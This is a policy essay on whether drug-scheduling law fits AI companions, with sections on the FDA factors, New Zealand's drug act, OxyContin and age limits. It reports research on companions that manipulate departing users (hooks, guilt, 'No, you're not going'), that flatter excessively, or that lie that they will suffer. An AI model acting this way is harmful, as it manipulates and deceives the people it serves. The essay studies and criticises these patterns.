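The test would still be useful for comparing versions of one product. If people liked a companion as much after an update as before, but would do twice as many tasks for another conversation, the company would have made it harder to resist. That would be a good reason to investigate the update, though it would not show that the companion was harmful.

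### A companion against the eight factors

The factors fit companions to very different degrees.

| Factor | Does it fit a companion? | What officials would examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Potential for abuse | After rewording | Likelihood of use that the person cannot control |
| 2. Pharmacological effect | No, it presupposes a chemical | At most, the effects of traits such as warmth |
| 3. Scientific knowledge | After rewording | Research on a named version of the product |
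| 4. History and pattern of abuse | Yes, as pattern of use | Who uses it, how and for how long |
| 5. Scope, duration and significance of abuse | After rewording | How many people have lasting problems, and how serious |
| 6. Public health risk | Yes | Deaths, delusions, isolation |
| 7. Dependence | Yes, for psychological dependence | Failed attempts to stop, distress when without it |
| 8. Immediate precursor | No, it presupposes a chemical | Nothing comparable |

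The first factor needs the most rewording. Under the FDA's definition, talking to a companion to cheer oneself up is abuse unless it is part of a treatment. That would include a widower chatting on his wedding anniversary and a bored student flirting with a vampire character. Such a broad definition is tolerable for opioids, because a single non-medical dose can kill, but for companions it would cover every product on the market and so could not distinguish worrying products from harmless ones.

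A better definition would cover use that people repeatedly try and fail to limit, or that they continue despite serious harm. But this is close to the definition of addiction, so the first factor would largely repeat the seventh. Officials would also lose the ability to act early, because FDA can predict from a short study that people will take a drug for pleasure, but not that they will spend a year trying to quit.

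The second factor, pharmacological effect, has no good equivalent for AI companions. A drug's effect is fairly stable because every tablet contains the same molecule. Experiments can show what warmth or flattery does to users on average, but a companion writes something different to each user, and its maker can change the model overnight. The same problem affects the third factor, current scientific knowledge, because studies of an app as it was in 2024 may reveal little about the current version.

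The fourth factor is easier to apply to a companion than to an illegal drug. Officials estimate heroin use from surveys, arrests and overdoses, while a companion company has a record of every session. The fifth would depend on how officials defined abuse, and the sixth would have to rest largely on lawsuits and case reports until researchers measured rates of harm.

Only part of FDA's concept of dependence applies to AI companions. They cause no physical dependence, which FDA defines as the body's adaptation to repeated use of a drug. Psychological dependence, in FDA's definition, is impaired control caused by either a drug's rewarding effects or distress in its absence. Impaired control is worth looking for in companion users, but distress in the companion's absence is much less informative on its own, because it is part of the definition of attachment.

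The eighth factor, whether a substance is an immediate precursor of a controlled one, could do damage if officials applied it to AI companions. A companion's closest equivalent to a precursor is the language model behind it, which may also power a coding tool and a tax helper. The Act lets officials control an immediate precursor without making the usual findings about its own abuse potential. If they had the same power over software, they could extend control from one romance app to every product that uses the same model.

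### Company is not a medical use

If officials reworded the factors and found that a companion had high abuse potential, they could place it only in Schedule I, which includes heroin. Schedules II to V all require an accepted medical use, and a companion sold for company has none. Under the Act's ordinary rules, anyone who knowingly possessed the companion outside approved research would be committing a federal crime.

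A companion with low abuse potential and no accepted medical use would fit no schedule under the statute's literal wording, because Schedule I requires high abuse potential and the others require a medical use. The DEA has resolved this kind of gap by insisting that a drug without an accepted medical use must go in Schedule I, so its reading would put even a mild companion in the strictest schedule. Robert Mikos, a law professor cited by Lawrence and Pozen, criticizes that policy and argues for a more flexible approach.

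A company could avoid a ban by finding a medical use for its chatbot. The DEA has traditionally looked for randomised controlled trials as evidence of medical use, though Justice Department lawyers recently endorsed a looser test. A chatbot that treated depression might qualify and become available on prescription, while the same model sold as a friend remained illegal. Companies would have a strong incentive to describe friendship as therapy. Doctors would have to decide who could have a companion, although loneliness is not a diagnosis and most users are not looking for treatment.

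Relief from loneliness would count for little under these rules, however strong the evidence. Lawrence and Pozen point out that the statutory criteria leave out religious, creative, social and recreational benefits, and that this also affects who gets to testify. In the proceedings on moving marijuana to a lower schedule, the judge rejected witnesses who wanted to describe their experience as patients but had no academic training in the subject. A hearing on companions that followed this practice would exclude ordinary users, who know most about what the product is worth to them.

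### The missing schedule

Lawrence and Pozen mainly argue that the Act's five schedules amount to only two kinds of control. Schedule I is a ban, and Schedules II to V make doctors the gatekeepers. The Act doesn't cover drugs outside the schedules, such as alcohol, although other laws may. No schedule lets adults buy a drug for non-medical use under strict commercial rules.

*The right schedule for marijuana (among other drugs) does not yet exist*, a shorter article in *Science* by the same two law professors, uses marijuana to show that no federal schedule allows non-medical sales. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to finish moving marijuana from Schedule I to Schedule III. Non-medical sales would still be federal crimes under Schedule III, even though many states license them. The article adds that the UN drug treaties have the same gap.

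One proposal would add two schedules. Schedule A would cover very dangerous drugs such as heroin, which people could use under supervision at non-profit or government sites. Schedule B would cover drugs such as marijuana, which companies could sell if they registered and accepted limits on advertising, free samples, loyalty schemes, potency and lobbying. Officials choosing a schedule would consider a drug's social and recreational benefits, along with the costs of enforcing a ban.

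The case for new schedules rests on three problems, and AI companions raise similar ones. The first is that bans tend to fail once many people want a drug. When American authorities restricted prescription opioids, users turned to heroin and then to fentanyl. Annual opioid deaths rose from more than 20,000 in the late 2000s to nearly 80,000 in 2023. People who lost access to a legal companion could likewise download a model and run it at home, with no age check and nobody to notice a crisis.

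The second problem is that companies profit from heavy use and have the money to influence their regulators. This is at least as plausible for technology firms as for drug makers. The third problem is that experts cannot settle disputes about values, such as whether an AI friend is better than no friend.

Although it is only a proposal, Schedule B is therefore the closest thing in drug law to a category for companions. But it would not help officials decide which companions need control. They would still have to rely on abuse potential, which can't distinguish a manipulative product from one that people have good reason to like.

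Lawrence and Pozen acknowledge that the argument about bans also has exceptions. The DEA largely eliminated recreational use of methaqualone, a sedative sold as Quaalude, soon after it became popular in clubs in the 1970s, partly because safer sedatives remained fairly easy to get. A ban on one especially harmful companion might likewise succeed if users could move to a better one.

### How well scheduling has worked for new drugs

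The existing system has done better by its own criteria than these criticisms suggest. *Scheduling of Newly Emerging Drugs* (Coulson and Caulkins, 2012) identified 63 drugs that had emerged since 1971 and examined how the United Nations and five countries handled each one. It judged that at most seven of the American decisions were arguably mistakes, with perhaps one serious error toward too much control and one toward too little. The countries broadly agreed on what to control.

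This doesn't refute Lawrence and Pozen, because Coulson and Caulkins judged the decisions within the treaties' framework, which balances medical benefit against the risk of abuse. They note that many complaints about scheduling concern recreational or religious benefits that the treaties do not recognise. Officials can apply a rule consistently even when it leaves out something important. The sample may also make the system look better than it is, because it includes every new drug that these authorities placed in their strictest schedule but could more easily have missed a harmful drug that they all overlooked.

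Coulson and Caulkins also found that a temporary ban of 12 to 18 months can give researchers time to produce much better evidence before a final decision. That is attractive for a new drug with a few thousand users. But an AI companion may have millions of users before anyone studies it properly, and a ban would take it away from people already attached to it. It would also stop researchers from observing ordinary use, which is the evidence they most need. A temporary ban would make more sense for a new feature, such as a character that phones users at night, before it reached most users.

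### New Zealand's attempt to approve recreational drugs

New Zealand tried to create something like the missing schedule. In the early 2010s, its corner shops were selling synthetic cannabis, and whenever the government banned one compound, manufacturers switched to another. Parliament responded with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013, which passed by 119 votes to one. The Act banned all new recreational drugs by default, but a manufacturer could get approval by showing that its product posed no more than a low risk of harm to users. The manufacturer did not have to show any medical benefit. Shops could sell approved products only to adults, and supermarkets, petrol stations and corner shops could not sell them at all.

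The Act did not apply to alcohol or tobacco. Drugs that were already illegal, such as cannabis and MDMA, were not eligible for approval, so the scheme was open mainly to new compounds that scientists knew little about.

While the regulator prepared the full rules, it let several dozen existing products stay on sale with interim approval. The manufacturers had not yet run proper trials, so it based these approvals largely on the absence of reports of serious problems. Sales became concentrated in far fewer shops, where queues and disorder were easy to see, and users reported dependence, vomiting and psychosis. After protests, Parliament cancelled every interim approval in May 2014.

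It also barred the regulator from using animal tests as evidence that a product was safe, because the public objected to harming animals for recreational drugs. Researchers normally test a new compound on animals before giving it to people, so manufacturers had no practical way to prove low risk. The Act stayed in force, but no product is known to have won full approval, so a law meant to permit safer drugs has worked as a ban. Illegal synthetic cannabis remained on sale, and provisional figures from the coroner linked it to between 40 and 45 deaths in the year to mid-2018. Those deaths do not prove that the approved products would have been safer, since nobody had tested those products properly.

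A similar law for companions would not need animal tests, so it could avoid the rule that finally closed New Zealand's scheme. The problem of interim approval would be harder to avoid, because companions are already on sale and a regulator would have to decide what to do with them during trials. If it let them all stay because few users had complained, it would repeat New Zealand's mistake, and one widely reported death could end the scheme. Removing them all to protect users would impose a sudden loss on the many who are attached to them. The regulator could instead let existing products stay on sale only if their makers reported serious incidents and began trials by a fixed date, which would at least produce the evidence that New Zealand's regulator never had.

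## How a companion differs from a drug, and what follows for design

Trials of an AI companion might take a year, and by the time they ended the company could be selling a very different companion under the same name. Drug regulators seldom have this problem. Doctors can still learn something useful from 1960s trials of the sedative diazepam because the drug has not changed.

### Safety results that expire

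A companion combines a language model, hidden instructions from the company, a memory of the user and often a character that another user wrote. A change to any of these can alter how it behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, by Knox, Bradford and colleagues, quotes the company's admission that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". A trial of ChatGPT that ended in March would not have tested the updated model.

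Test results can also become outdated even if the app isn't updated. After six months, two people who downloaded the same app have companions that remember different things and may behave differently. Behavior can change even within a single conversation. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* quotes OpenAI's statement that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", so a companion that handles a suicidal message well in a ten-message test might handle it badly after 500 messages.

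Companions can still be worth testing even though they change regularly, as some medicines do. Manufacturers update the flu vaccine most years to match the strains in circulation, and American regulators accept limited new evidence each time because the rest of the product stays the same. A regulator of companions would likewise need a rule for what evidence each kind of change requires. Writing one would be harder than for vaccines, because a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour in ways its developers don't expect.

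### Control after the sale

A companion's provider can know that a user has been talking for nine hours and that it is four in the morning, and it can slow the conversation down, suggest a break or end it. In this respect the provider resembles a bartender more than a distiller, who cannot know that a customer is on her eighth whisky. We expect more of bartenders than of distillers because bartenders can see the drinker.

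A provider's control over a companion after release looks like an advantage. OpenAI could remove its flattering update for every user, while a drug company that recalls a bad batch has to rely on people to check the medicines they have at home. But a provider can use the same control to find out which messages keep each user talking. It also has to analyse intimate conversations to notice that someone is in trouble, and unlike a bartender, it keeps transcripts of them.

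Changing or withdrawing a companion can itself harm users. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface, some users mourned the old model. Recalling a batch of tablets doesn't cause this kind of grief. A provider that discovers a dangerous trait in a companion may have to choose between leaving the trait in place and changing a character that people love.

Companies have no control over companions that people run on their own computers. When they do keep control of a companion, they have more responsibility for what happens to its users, but that control makes the companion safer only if they use it for that purpose.

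### What "triggers dopamine" proves

People often call chatbots addictive because they "trigger dopamine", a chemical messenger that helps the brain learn about rewards. Shen and Yoon's *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (2025) makes this argument more carefully. It identifies four features that may encourage addiction: unpredictable replies, replies that appear instantly and word by word, notifications, and empathetic, agreeable replies. Shen and Yoon compare the unpredictable replies to a slot machine, since uncertainty about a reward tends to increase dopamine release. They compare the word-by-word display to the machine's graphics, which signal that a reward may be coming.

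Ordinary rewards, such as a good dinner, also involve dopamine, so the dopamine claim doesn't distinguish companions from them. Cocaine is unusual because it blocks the process that clears dopamine from the gaps between brain cells, which keeps the signal high whether or not anything good has happened. Food, jokes and praise act on the brain through the senses, and the dopamine response usually shrinks as the reward becomes predictable. A companion's messages work like praise. That doesn't make them safe, because gambling also works through the senses and some people become addicted to it.

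The comparison with slot machines also has a weakness. A slot machine's reward is uncertain because most plays lose, whereas nearly every reply from a companion is at least pleasant. The wording of those replies varies, but so does the wording of a human friend's. The comparison fits better when an app lets users regenerate a reply until they get one they love. Researchers could test this without brain scans by giving half the users a regenerate button and comparing how often people in each half stayed longer than they had planned.

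The evidence for the four features is slight so far. When Shen and colleagues later studied Reddit accounts of chatbot addiction, they found support for two of them. Agreeable replies contributed in 13 accounts and instant replies in two. Users may not notice how unpredictability affects them, so its absence from these findings is only weak evidence that it has no effect.

More importantly, language lets a companion lie to its user, which a drug cannot do. For example, it can tell her that it will suffer if she leaves. Regulators could object to this as deception without showing that it damaged anyone's health, and none of the tools for assessing drugs has a criterion for it. The effect of such a message also depends on who reads it. "Please don't leave, I need you!" may seem creepy to a stranger, but someone who has loved the character for a year may find it hard to resist.

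### What happened when users said goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested messages of this kind. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections of conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, as did more than half of the longest conversations.

They then examined six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness companion, gave no manipulative replies. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would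 lower it to 31%.

To measure the effect of these replies, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

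| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average stay afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | — | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
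| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neglect ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

(A further 3% of the manipulative replies ignored the goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.)

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper reports that people sent up to 14 times as many messages after the hook as after a neutral goodbye, but this ratio is so large partly because people sent almost nothing after the neutral goodbye. The hook added about 82 seconds and three messages, one of which was often just a question about what the companion wanted to say.

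People seem to have stayed after the hook out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but barely changed expected enjoyment. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. Statistical analysis of the main experiment also pointed to curiosity, and to anger as one reason people sent more messages after each of the five replies. Guilt explained none of the effect, though it might matter more in a long relationship. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing, and 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one who offered to return "after 8:00 pm EST" when the companion described grabbing their arm.

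The experiment shows that a single sentence can delay people who have decided to leave. It does not show that the delay harms them, or that such messages lead to compulsive use over months. The participants were new to the companion and had just finished a session they were paid for, so they had less reason to stay than a devoted user, but perhaps also less reason to leave quickly.

The rates in the apps don't show that companies planned the manipulation, either. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it came from how companies optimised the models, from developers' instructions or from unplanned effects of fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a product. On three of the apps they talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may be clingy because users wrote them that way. But if a company tested all six replies for retention, the hook would easily score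 highest. Complaints would be unlikely to stop the company from using it, since people were no more inclined to quit over the hook than over a neutral goodbye.

### Faults in features

Flourish's result suggests that manipulative goodbyes are a fault of particular products, not of companions in general. Designers call such faults dark patterns. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes these as deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for those that exploit a bond with a humanlike AI.

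Some of these patterns are in the app's fixed text. Character.AI warned people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". According to 404 Media, an app called Cute AI let departing users choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". These faults are the easiest to correct because the company can rewrite the message. Manipulation in a model's replies is harder to remove because it can reappear in new words.

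*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* has the broadest list of possible faults, with 18 traits, four of which Knox and colleagues analyse in detail. A companion may have no natural endpoint, so that a user feels guilty about ever leaving. It may vanish suddenly when its maker closes the product. It may show high attachment anxiety, acting jealous or needy when the user sees other people. And it may make users so protective of it that they resist shutting it down even when they think it is dangerous. In one experiment the paper cites, people were more likely to leave a small robot on if it had fearfully objected to being turned off.

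The list is a set of hypotheses, as the paper acknowledges. The team included any trait its members found plausibly harmful, and took some ideas from science fiction. One of the 18 is the ability to offer healthier relationships than humans can, which many lonely people would consider the best reason to have a companion. The list is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than what to ban.

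In *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act* (2025), the law lecturer Will Mbioh argues that people with few other sources of comfort use social media compulsively to cope, and that removing features such as autoplay will do little for them. He calls such features "risk multipliers" that act on existing loneliness and distress, and expects larger gains from mental-health care and community services.

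The idea of a multiplier supports changing the features. Suppose that 4% of lonely users and 0.5% of other users would develop a serious problem with a plain companion, and that manipulative goodbyes double both rates. Removing the goodbyes would spare four in 100 lonely users but only one in 200 others, so already vulnerable users would gain the most. Mbioh is right that 4% of lonely users would still develop a serious problem, and that a better app would not give them friends.

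He also finds it inconsistent for European law to treat users as conditioned by features and then expect them to switch those features off. But people's self-control often varies, so someone who can't ignore a companion's message at midnight may be able to turn off notifications at noon. Optional controls can therefore help, though mostly people who already know they have a problem.

### How to test and train a companion

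If the faults are in features, companies should test features separately. The goodbye experiment did this by changing only one message. A trial can also test several features at once. Four features, such as memory, a warm tone, notifications and a regenerate button, can each be switched on or off to make 16 versions. If researchers assigned 200 people to each version, they could compare 1,600 people who had any given feature with 1,600 who did not. This would take 3,200 people, while four separate trials of the same precision would take 12,800. The combined trial would also give some indication of whether two features do more harm together than alone, as the British trial suggested for warmth and emotional conversation.

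Companies should repeat some tests after every update. The audit of goodbyes would be cheap to repeat because another model plays the user. But if an app gives no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, as Flourish did, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. For an app whose users say goodbye a million times a day, that would be up to 15,000 manipulative replies daily, so a large provider should run thousands of tests. Automated tests can only detect what a companion writes, so a company would still need trials with human users after major changes to learn how it affects people.

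Companies should also stop rewarding time spent, both when they train models and when they choose between versions of an app. Knox and colleagues suggest that many harmful traits may come from optimising for engagement, or from giving people what they want now at the expense of what they want on reflection, like handing a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit. Asking users to rate each reply would not solve the problem, because people often reward flattery. Companies would do better to ask some users at the start how long they want to talk, then record how often the conversation ends near that time. They could also ask the next day whether those users were glad they had stayed. Companies would still need to check these measures occasionally against users' sleep and contact with friends, since a model can learn to score well on any single measure without helping anyone.

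Memory and warmth are harder to deal with than manipulative goodbyes because they are both useful and risky. A companion that remembers a user's last suicidal crisis may recognise the next one sooner. Yet Shen and colleagues suggest that memory also keeps users coming back by making them feel understood. It also makes switching to a rival app harder. Letting users take their history to another product would preserve much of the benefit and make switching easier.

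A companion's warmth needs adjusting more than removing, because a cold companion would give much less comfort. It can be warm without being needy. Knox and colleagues recommend that it respond to a user's evening plans with something like "Enjoy your time with friends!" They also suggest giving relationships a possible ending, as with some Tamagotchi, the virtual pets of the 1990s, which grew up, found a partner and moved away. That might be kinder than a sudden closure, but the user should decide when it happens, because someone who did not want the story to end would still lose the companion.

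Users can also want traits that seem harmful. Character.AI has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend", whose neediness is part of the story. A designer could allow jealousy in the story while ensuring that the app lets users leave as soon as they say they need to sleep.

### The warning from OxyContin

Making a product less addictive can drive its users to something worse. OxyContin is a slow-release brand of the opioid oxycodone. People who misused it often crushed the tablets and then snorted or injected them to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010, its maker replaced it with a version much harder to crush.

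Misuse of OxyContin fell, but many users seem to have switched to heroin. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compares American states and finds that heroin deaths rose most after the reformulation where OxyContin misuse had been most common. It finds less evidence that opioid deaths fell overall. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that heroin deaths replaced other opioid deaths one for one. The longer-term effect may be worse, since *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) concludes that the move to illegal markets raised the total overdose rate.

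Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to the new tablet. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, studied West Virginia, where most opioid tablets were generic products, not OxyContin. They found that the shift towards deaths from illegal opioids fitted the 2011 peak in all prescription opioid shipments somewhat better than the arrival of the new OxyContin in 2010. This weakens the case against the reformulation but not the broader warning, because in both explanations people turned to more dangerous drugs when a legal supply became harder to get or misuse. The new tablet may also have stopped some people from starting, as Alpert pointed out to the American Economic Association. Studies of existing users would miss such a benefit.

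The tablet also shows the danger of correcting the wrong feature. People could still misuse it by swallowing it, and *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* notes that snorting and injecting oral opioids played no part in most Canadian opioid deaths. A companion that reminds users to take breaks but still encourages their delusions would have the same weakness.

In an account collected by Shen and colleagues, one companion user frustrated by Character.AI's filters switched to an unfiltered app and developed a compulsive sexual habit there. But some teenagers in the Drexel study simply stopped using Character.AI when its filters made it dull. The pressure to find a substitute is probably weaker than with opioids because companions cause no physical withdrawal, though an alternative takes only minutes to install.

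The risk that users will switch to another app should depend on whether they value what they lose. Few people would switch because their companion had stopped making them feel guilty about going to bed, and the hook at the end of a conversation did not make people expect to enjoy staying. Companies can probably remove such features quickly and safely. Removing romance or warmth is riskier, because people often come for them. A company planning such a change could first introduce it for a random group and ask those users some months later what they were doing instead. It should count users leaving for a less safe product as a harm of the change, even though they would no longer appear in its records.

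### Assistants and agents

Another advantage of testing features is that nobody has to decide first whether ChatGPT is a companion, because a goodbye that makes the user feel guilty is the same fault in an assistant as in a romance app. The Virginia commission's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends that legislation target design features rather than content.

General assistants also have features that can keep people using them. Many end an answer by offering to do something more, which can be helpful or can draw the user into continuing without need. Some of the compulsive questioners whom Shen and colleagues studied told themselves that they were being productive. One user repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but could not stay away. Warmth has little to do with this kind of use, so a test designed for companions would not detect it. A better test would give one group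 of users an assistant that offers a next step after every answer and another group an assistant that stops when it has answered, then check which group finishes its work sooner.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software or booking travel with little supervision, fit the drug comparison worst. An agent may work for three hours while its user does something else, so a long running time is not evidence of compulsion. The more likely problem is that people hand over so much work that they can no longer do it or check it themselves. Designers would need to test whether users can still complete a task alone, which no measure of abuse potential covers.

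Agents could still manipulate users who try to leave. If a user cancels a task, a warning that half the files will be lost is useful when it is true, but a claim that the agent will be disappointed gives the user no information they need. For any message that delays a user from leaving, designers could ask whether it is true and whether the user would want to know it before they go.

### Slot machines and cigarettes

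A slot machine is in some ways a better model for a companion than a drug. Like a companion, it works through experience instead of chemistry and runs on software, and its maker can adjust features such as the speed of play or the number of near misses separately. In many places, laboratories test the software before a casino may use it, and significant changes need fresh approval. Companions need something close to this. The comparison is weaker on benefits, because few gamblers rely on a slot machine for comfort in a crisis or would mourn its removal. Companions are also harder to test, because nobody can list everything one might write, whereas a laboratory can calculate a slot machine's odds exactly and they are the same for every player.

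Nicotine keeps people smoking, but the smoke does most of the damage, which is why other nicotine products scored so far below cigarettes in the expert ranking. Designers of companions should ask whether the trait that keeps users coming back is also the one that harms them. If a user returns because she is fond of a character, but its flattery damages her judgment, the company could reduce the flattery without changing the rest of the character.

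Cigarettes also show how a design rule can fail. Manufacturers sold "light" cigarettes that produced less tar when tested on a smoking machine. Smokers took deeper and more frequent puffs, and often blocked the holes in the filter that diluted the smoke, so they inhaled much more tar than the machine had measured. A limit on the length of each conversation could fail in the same way if users started more conversations. Regulators would need to measure how people used the product after the limit took effect, including overnight.

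## Which drug-style controls fit AI companions

Legislators have borrowed several controls from the law on drugs, alcohol and gambling, including rules on how long people may talk to a companion. *Digital Addiction Is a Public Health Problem* distinguishes three models and suggests that gambling is perhaps the closest match. Tobacco law restricts access and makes smoking less socially acceptable, opioid law allows use under a doctor's supervision, and gambling law permits the activity but requires safer design.

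Most companion laws so far combine the tobacco and gambling models.

| Law | Where it stands | Main controls on companions |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Reminders that the user is talking to AI, help for suicidal users |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Similar rules, plus break reminders and limits on sexual content for minors |
| Hawaii's law | In force | Similar, with protections for minors |
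| Laws in nine other US states | Passed, starting in 2027 | Similar, mostly with protections for minors |
| GUARD Act (US) | Bill that passed a Senate committee in April 2026 | No companions for under-18s, age checks for all users |
| KIDS Act (US) | Bill that passed the House in June 2026 | Help for suicidal users, public education |
| KIDS Act (EU) | Proposal of September 2026 | No features likely to make minors emotionally dependent |
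| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft in December 2025, new measures by November 2026 | In the draft: break reminders, easy exit, parental consent |

(The American and European KIDS Acts share only a name.)

### Approval and recall

An American company must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but most software needs no such proof. In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) proposes that companies be required to show, before launch, that an AI companion keeps to guardrails on subjects such as suicide and doesn't encourage excessive use or displace human relationships.

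Bernstein's proposal would also change which products fall under health regulation. American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating depression, so a company can avoid health regulation by selling its chatbot as a friend, even if people use it like a therapy app. Bernstein would classify products by their effect on health instead of their maker's intention. She notes that regulators have widened the medical device category before, when they began to include some standalone software in 2013.

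A product's impact on health is a better test for companions than its intended use, because most companion use happens on products sold for something else. But dating apps, television and running shoes also affect people's health, so a law would need a threshold, such as a minimum size of effect. Congress would also have to change the current statute, which defines a medical device by its intended use.

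Proving that a companion doesn't displace human relationships would be especially hard. A trial can never show that an effect is exactly zero, only that it is probably smaller than some limit. If the regulator set the limit at a drop of 0.10 standard deviations in contact with friends, a company would need roughly 1,600 people in each group. It might also have to repeat the trial after each major change to the model. OpenAI could afford this, but a start-up with a gentler product might not, so the rule could protect the largest companies from competition.

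Bernstein considers recall more urgent than approval, because so many companions are already on the market. Carmakers start most recalls themselves, but they know a regulator can order one. They can also correct some faults by sending new software to every car, which American regulators count as a recall. A companion's provider could do the same, as OpenAI did voluntarily when it withdrew its flattering update.

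A companion can be recalled only after somebody notices a fault, so Bernstein would require companies to report adverse effects and changes in how people use their products, such as the hours they spend. She argues that this wouldn't create too much paperwork, because companies already collect such data for advertising and training. The reporting duty might be more valuable than the recall power, because nobody outside the companies can currently calculate how often companions harm people.

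Critics also say that drug-style approval is too restrictive for software. Bernstein answers that a refusal is seldom final. The FDA responds to more than a third of new drug applications with a letter listing faults to correct, and most companies that resubmit eventually succeed. If a foreign company ignored American rules, she would have Apple and Google remove its app from their American stores. This would stop many casual users, but not people who use a website or run a model at home.

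### When a ban is really a recall

Bernstein also argues that bills to ban companions for minors already work as recalls, because they remove unsafe products from the market for children and let companies bring them back after redesigning them. She hopes that calling the bills recalls will reduce the opposition that the word "ban" provokes.

Her description fits some bills much better than others. A recall normally begins with a defect and ends when the maker has corrected it. New York's proposed S9051 is fairly close to a recall because it would bar chatbots from using specific features with minors, including emotional appeals and memory of personal information. A company could remove these features and keep its younger users.

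The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would bar everyone under 18 from using AI companions. A company could still offer teenagers a chatbot that didn't simulate friendship, but that would be a different product rather than a repaired version of the companion. Even if a large trial showed that some companion helped lonely 17-year-olds, they couldn't use it. The bill therefore sets an age limit, like the one on alcohol, and its supporters need to defend it as one. To make it a recall, Congress would have to add a way for companies to present evidence and offer their products to minors again.

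### Age limits

Legislators disagree about whether companions need a minimum age. California's governor vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have barred minors from using them. Australia has an enforceable online safety code that relies heavily on access gates and content filters to limit exposure to harmful replies. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) calls these controls "locks and blocks".

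The European Parliament and the European Commission differ on whether to set a minimum age for AI companions. In November 2025, MEPs voted 483 to 82 for a non-binding resolution (European Parliament, *Protection of minors online*, 2025) that proposed a minimum age of 16 unless parents consent (European Parliament, *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*). The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on certain social networks and video platforms (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). It sets no equivalent age for companions, but would regulate how companies design them.

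ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* makes the fullest case against bans. The think tank accepts that recent suicides and other cases show a need for regulation. But it argues that a ban would take away support that is available at any hour, including when a young person has nobody else to talk to. To enforce a ban, companies would have to check everyone's age, so adults would need to show identity documents, which some don't have, or submit to a face scan. Children would often get round the checks.

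The argument about lost support is stronger for ChatGPT than for dedicated companion products, which handled adolescent emergencies much worse in the study that JCOTS cites. A ban on companion products alone would leave teenagers with the chatbots that did better, but such a ban is hard to draft. ITIF points out that the original CHAT Act, another Senate bill, was presented as covering companions but would also have covered ChatGPT and even Siri. Its sponsor has since introduced a version that separates chatbots into tiers.

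ITIF also rejects the comparison with alcohol and cigarettes, because these contain the same dangerous chemicals whatever the brand, while chatbots differ from one another. This is true, but it doesn't rule out an age limit. The expert ranking showed that nicotine products also differ greatly in harm, yet American law sets the same minimum age for e-cigarettes and cigarettes. A single limit is easier to enforce than a separate one for each product. The better objection is that a companion, unlike a cigarette, may do a teenager some good.

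Age checks are less precise than they sound. ITIF cites a 99.3% success rate for 13-to-17-year-olds from Yoti, a company that estimates age from faces. Yoti counts a check as successful if the software judges a teenager to be under 25. A service that used this cutoff would catch nearly all teenagers who took the test themselves, but it would also ask many people in their early twenties for further proof.

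Instead of checks for everyone, ITIF would let parents set a "child flag" on a phone or computer and would require apps to look for it. This protects adults' privacy, but it depends on parents knowing there is a problem. In a French survey reported in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026), 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used generative AI at least weekly, while parents' answers suggested 26%. Of the children that age who used it, 14% said they confided in it. A flag that was on by default for any device sold for a child would reach more of them.

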